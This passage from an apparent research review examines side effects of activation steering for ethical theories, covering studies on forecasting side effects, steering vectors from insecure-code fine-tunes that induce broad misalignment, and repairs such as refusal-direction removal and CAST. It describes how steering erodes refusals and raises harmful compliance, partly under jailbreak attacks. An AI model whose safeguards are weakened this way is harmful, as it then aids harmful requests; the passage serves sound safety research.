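If overlap with refusal predicted the damage, a developer could check a vector before using it. Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this kind of check in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), using 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect as the slope of a behaviour's score against the steering strength.

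Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a reliable side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made answers more elaborate or terser. That could mislead anyone testing an ethical vector, since rubrics tend to favour longer answers.

Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two values is steered, and no symmetric measure, such as similarity, can predict that difference. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

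Ong and colleagues therefore estimated what happens to a vector as it passes through later layers. From ordinary, unsteered text, they trained a matrix $W$ to predict activations four or five layers after the point of steering. They also trained a probe $r_j$ to detect each behaviour $j$ there. The forecast for steering along $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

Suppose $v_i$ is (1, 0) and the probe for refusal is (0, 1). The two are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. If the layers in between turn $v_i$ into (0.6, −0.5), the forecast is −0.5, which means less refusal.

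The forecasts were more accurate than plain similarity but far from exact. Their rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for similarity. Among the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on the cases it ranked highest, and the difference between the two methods could be chance. The forecasts also identified only about a fifth of the largest side effects, so a developer could use them to decide what to test first but not to replace testing.

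Ong and colleagues' results on refusal conflict with the safety audit by Li and colleagues. Ong and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal (−0.02 to −0.10), whereas the audit's findings imply a clearly positive one. Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict, but their tests were very different. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests and found the clearest link under attack. Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, only one of which was about safety. Models have little reason to refuse a coding question, so including such prompts would dilute any effect. The audit's correlations also seem to rest on only nine or ten vectors per model, judging by its reported statistics. A large overlap with the refusal direction is still a reason to worry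 about a vector, but a small overlap is no evidence that the vector is safe.

### Vectors built from misaligned models

The way researchers build some vectors causes a more serious problem. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same coding requests. They averaged the difference in activations at each layer, then added three times that average to the original model's activations at a few layers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark that received a coherent, harmful answer.

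| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5 27B. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase, so the content of the fine-tuning mattered.

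Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. That comparison isn't quite fair, because they steered with three times the average change that fine-tuning had made. In a separate test of steering strength on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate was 0.3% at a strength of 1 and peaked at 37.4% at 2.5. It fell to zero at a strength of 5, but only because the answers had become incoherent, so testing only that strength could have made the vector look harmless.

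The result also differs from the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found, which appeared mainly in answers to innocent questions. The benchmarks in this study consist of harmful requests, and they show that a vector from one narrow task can cause broad misalignment by weakening refusals across many kinds of harm.

One way to build an ethical steering vector is to fine-tune a model on Kantian analyses and subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The vector would then contain everything that fine-tuning changed, including any damage to safety. Subtracting the original model's activations under one instruction from its activations under another avoids that source of damage, but the resulting vector could still overlap with the model's representation of refusal.

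### Removing the overlap with refusal

Since refusal has a direction, the simplest repair is to subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along it. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v^\perp = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

If $v = (1, -2)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so adding $v$ pushes the model away from refusal. Subtracting −1 times $\hat r$ means adding (0.6, 0.8), which gives $v^\perp = (1.6, -1.2)$. Its dot product with $\hat r$ is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so adding $v^\perp$ doesn't push the model along the refusal direction.

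The repair preserves everything perpendicular to refusal, but not necessarily the intended trait. It changes the first coordinate from 1 to 1.6, which would strengthen a trait that depended on that coordinate. It also changes the second from −2 to −1.2, which would weaken a trait that depended on making that coordinate more negative.

In Li and colleagues' tests, this repair reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change fell from 3.3 to 2.5 points without attacks and from 20.6 to 17.4 points under one attack. These averages count increases and decreases alike because the repair also removes overlap that strengthens refusal. A Kantian vector that happened to make a model more cautious would therefore lose some of that protection.

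Overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors, but removing it solved about a fifth of the problem, probably because vectors with this overlap also tended to have other components that affect refusal. The overlap would then predict the problem well without causing most of it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In two small models, even five directions together did not fully capture refusal across a broad range of contexts. Later layers can also recreate a push along the refusal direction after a developer has removed that direction from the vector.

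### Learning which part to remove

In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) stopped assuming that the refusal direction was the right one to remove. Their method, CAST, starts with a random direction $\hat r$, removes it from the steering vector with the formula above and restores the vector's original length. In the example, removing the direction shortens the vector from 2.24 to 2, so CAST would multiply (1.6, −1.2) by 1.12 to get about (1.79, −1.34).

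It then adjusts $\hat r$ to solve

$$\min_{\hat r}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le 0.$$

The safety loss is high when steering makes words such as "cannot" less likely at the start of a reply to a harmful request. The effect loss measures how much the repaired vector's outputs differ from the original vector's on prompts about the intended trait. The third loss covers false refusals of harmless requests. Training raises a limit's weight when the solution breaks that limit and lowers it when the solution is within the limit, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

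Li and Kasneci tested steering vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven tests, six of which included attacks.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
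| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

CAST also worked on three kinds of attack that it hadn't seen in training. On average, the repaired vectors had 105% of the original vectors' effect on the trait in the smaller Qwen model, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen. Scores for knowledge, maths and instruction following were mostly within a few points of those with the original vectors.

However, steering towards a trait lost about 25% of its effect in the larger Qwen model, and in Llama, false refusals on borderline harmless questions rose by up to 4 points compared with the original vector. Li and Kasneci report that harmful compliance never ended up more than 5 points above the unsteered level, but that holds only after averaging over the traits. For corrigibility in Llama at the highest steering strength, harmful compliance was still 12.5 points above the unsteered level under one attack.

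A developer can also make the model safer by accepting a smaller increase in the trait. For power-seeking in the larger Qwen model, the original vector raised the trait score by 1.64 points on a 10-point scale. The strictest effect limit kept 1.52 points of that increase and brought harmful compliance 2.7 points below the unsteered level, while the loosest kept 0.65 points and brought harmful compliance 4 points below. When the researchers dropped both limits for corrigibility in Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points. Training can therefore separate the harmful part of a vector from the useful part, but only if it explicitly protects the useful part.

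The repair is also specific to each vector. The directions that CAST removed for the three traits had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Removing their average from a sycophancy vector cut the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing a direction learned for sycophancy itself brought compliance below the unsteered level. A Kantian vector and a utilitarian one would therefore need separate repairs. Each takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a model of this size.

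CAST would not make either vector more faithful to its theory. The effect limit preserves whatever the original vector does, so if a Kantian vector mostly adds a general request for ethical reasoning, the repaired vector will do the same. The harmless training prompts would have to include moral dilemmas, or the model might learn to refuse a question about lying to a murderer because it mentions murder.

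### What to measure for an ethical vector

No study appears to have measured these effects for vectors built for ethical theories. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun counted refusals, and their quality limits allowed a rise of at most two percentage points. But they tested only moral dilemmas, which a well-behaved model has little reason to refuse. Yuan and colleagues checked for losses in general abilities but not for changes in responses to harmful requests.

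Kantian and utilitarian vectors can be similar and still have different side effects. At the cosine of 0.875 used earlier, each vector has a component a quarter of its length along the direction in which they differ, and these components point opposite ways. If the refusal direction lay along that line, one vector would have a cosine of 0.25 with refusal and the other −0.25. The Kantian vector could then make a model refuse more while the utilitarian one made it refuse less. Researchers should test both, along with random vectors of the same length.

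Researchers could reuse the before-and-after tests for fine-tuning with each vector switched on. The safety questions should include simple attacks, since these revealed the largest effects in the audit, and borderline but harmless requests, to catch false refusals. Another set of questions should hide an ethical problem in a routine task, as in the email about the acquisition, to test whether the model still mentions the problem.

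Steering strength matters as much as the choice of questions. Weak steering may leave safety intact because it has little effect. In Xu and Sun's main test, no vector met their standard for usefulness, which required a minimum gain in the score for the vector's own moral theory. Safety tests have to use the strength at which the vector improves Kantian reasoning, and researchers should report coherence alongside every rate of harmful answers.

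Once the vector is turned off, and with no randomness in the choice of words, the model should answer the same prompt in a new conversation as it did before steering, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Any larger difference means the software is still adding the vector.

After steering stops, the model's own views are harder to recover in the same conversation, because the steered answer is still part of the text the model reads. If the user then asks for the model's own advice, the model may still answer in the Kantian style to be consistent with its earlier answer. Software also commonly stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and those would still come from the steered computation. Cao and colleagues steered only the prompt and the first few tokens of each reply, yet the replies as a whole became harmful, so steering can have effects well after it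 stops.

Three versions of the follow-up would separate these causes. In the first, the model continues from the stored results. In the second, it reprocesses the whole conversation without steering. In the third, it does the same, but with an unsteered answer in place of the steered one. A difference between the first two would come from the stored results, and a difference between the last two would come from the steered text.
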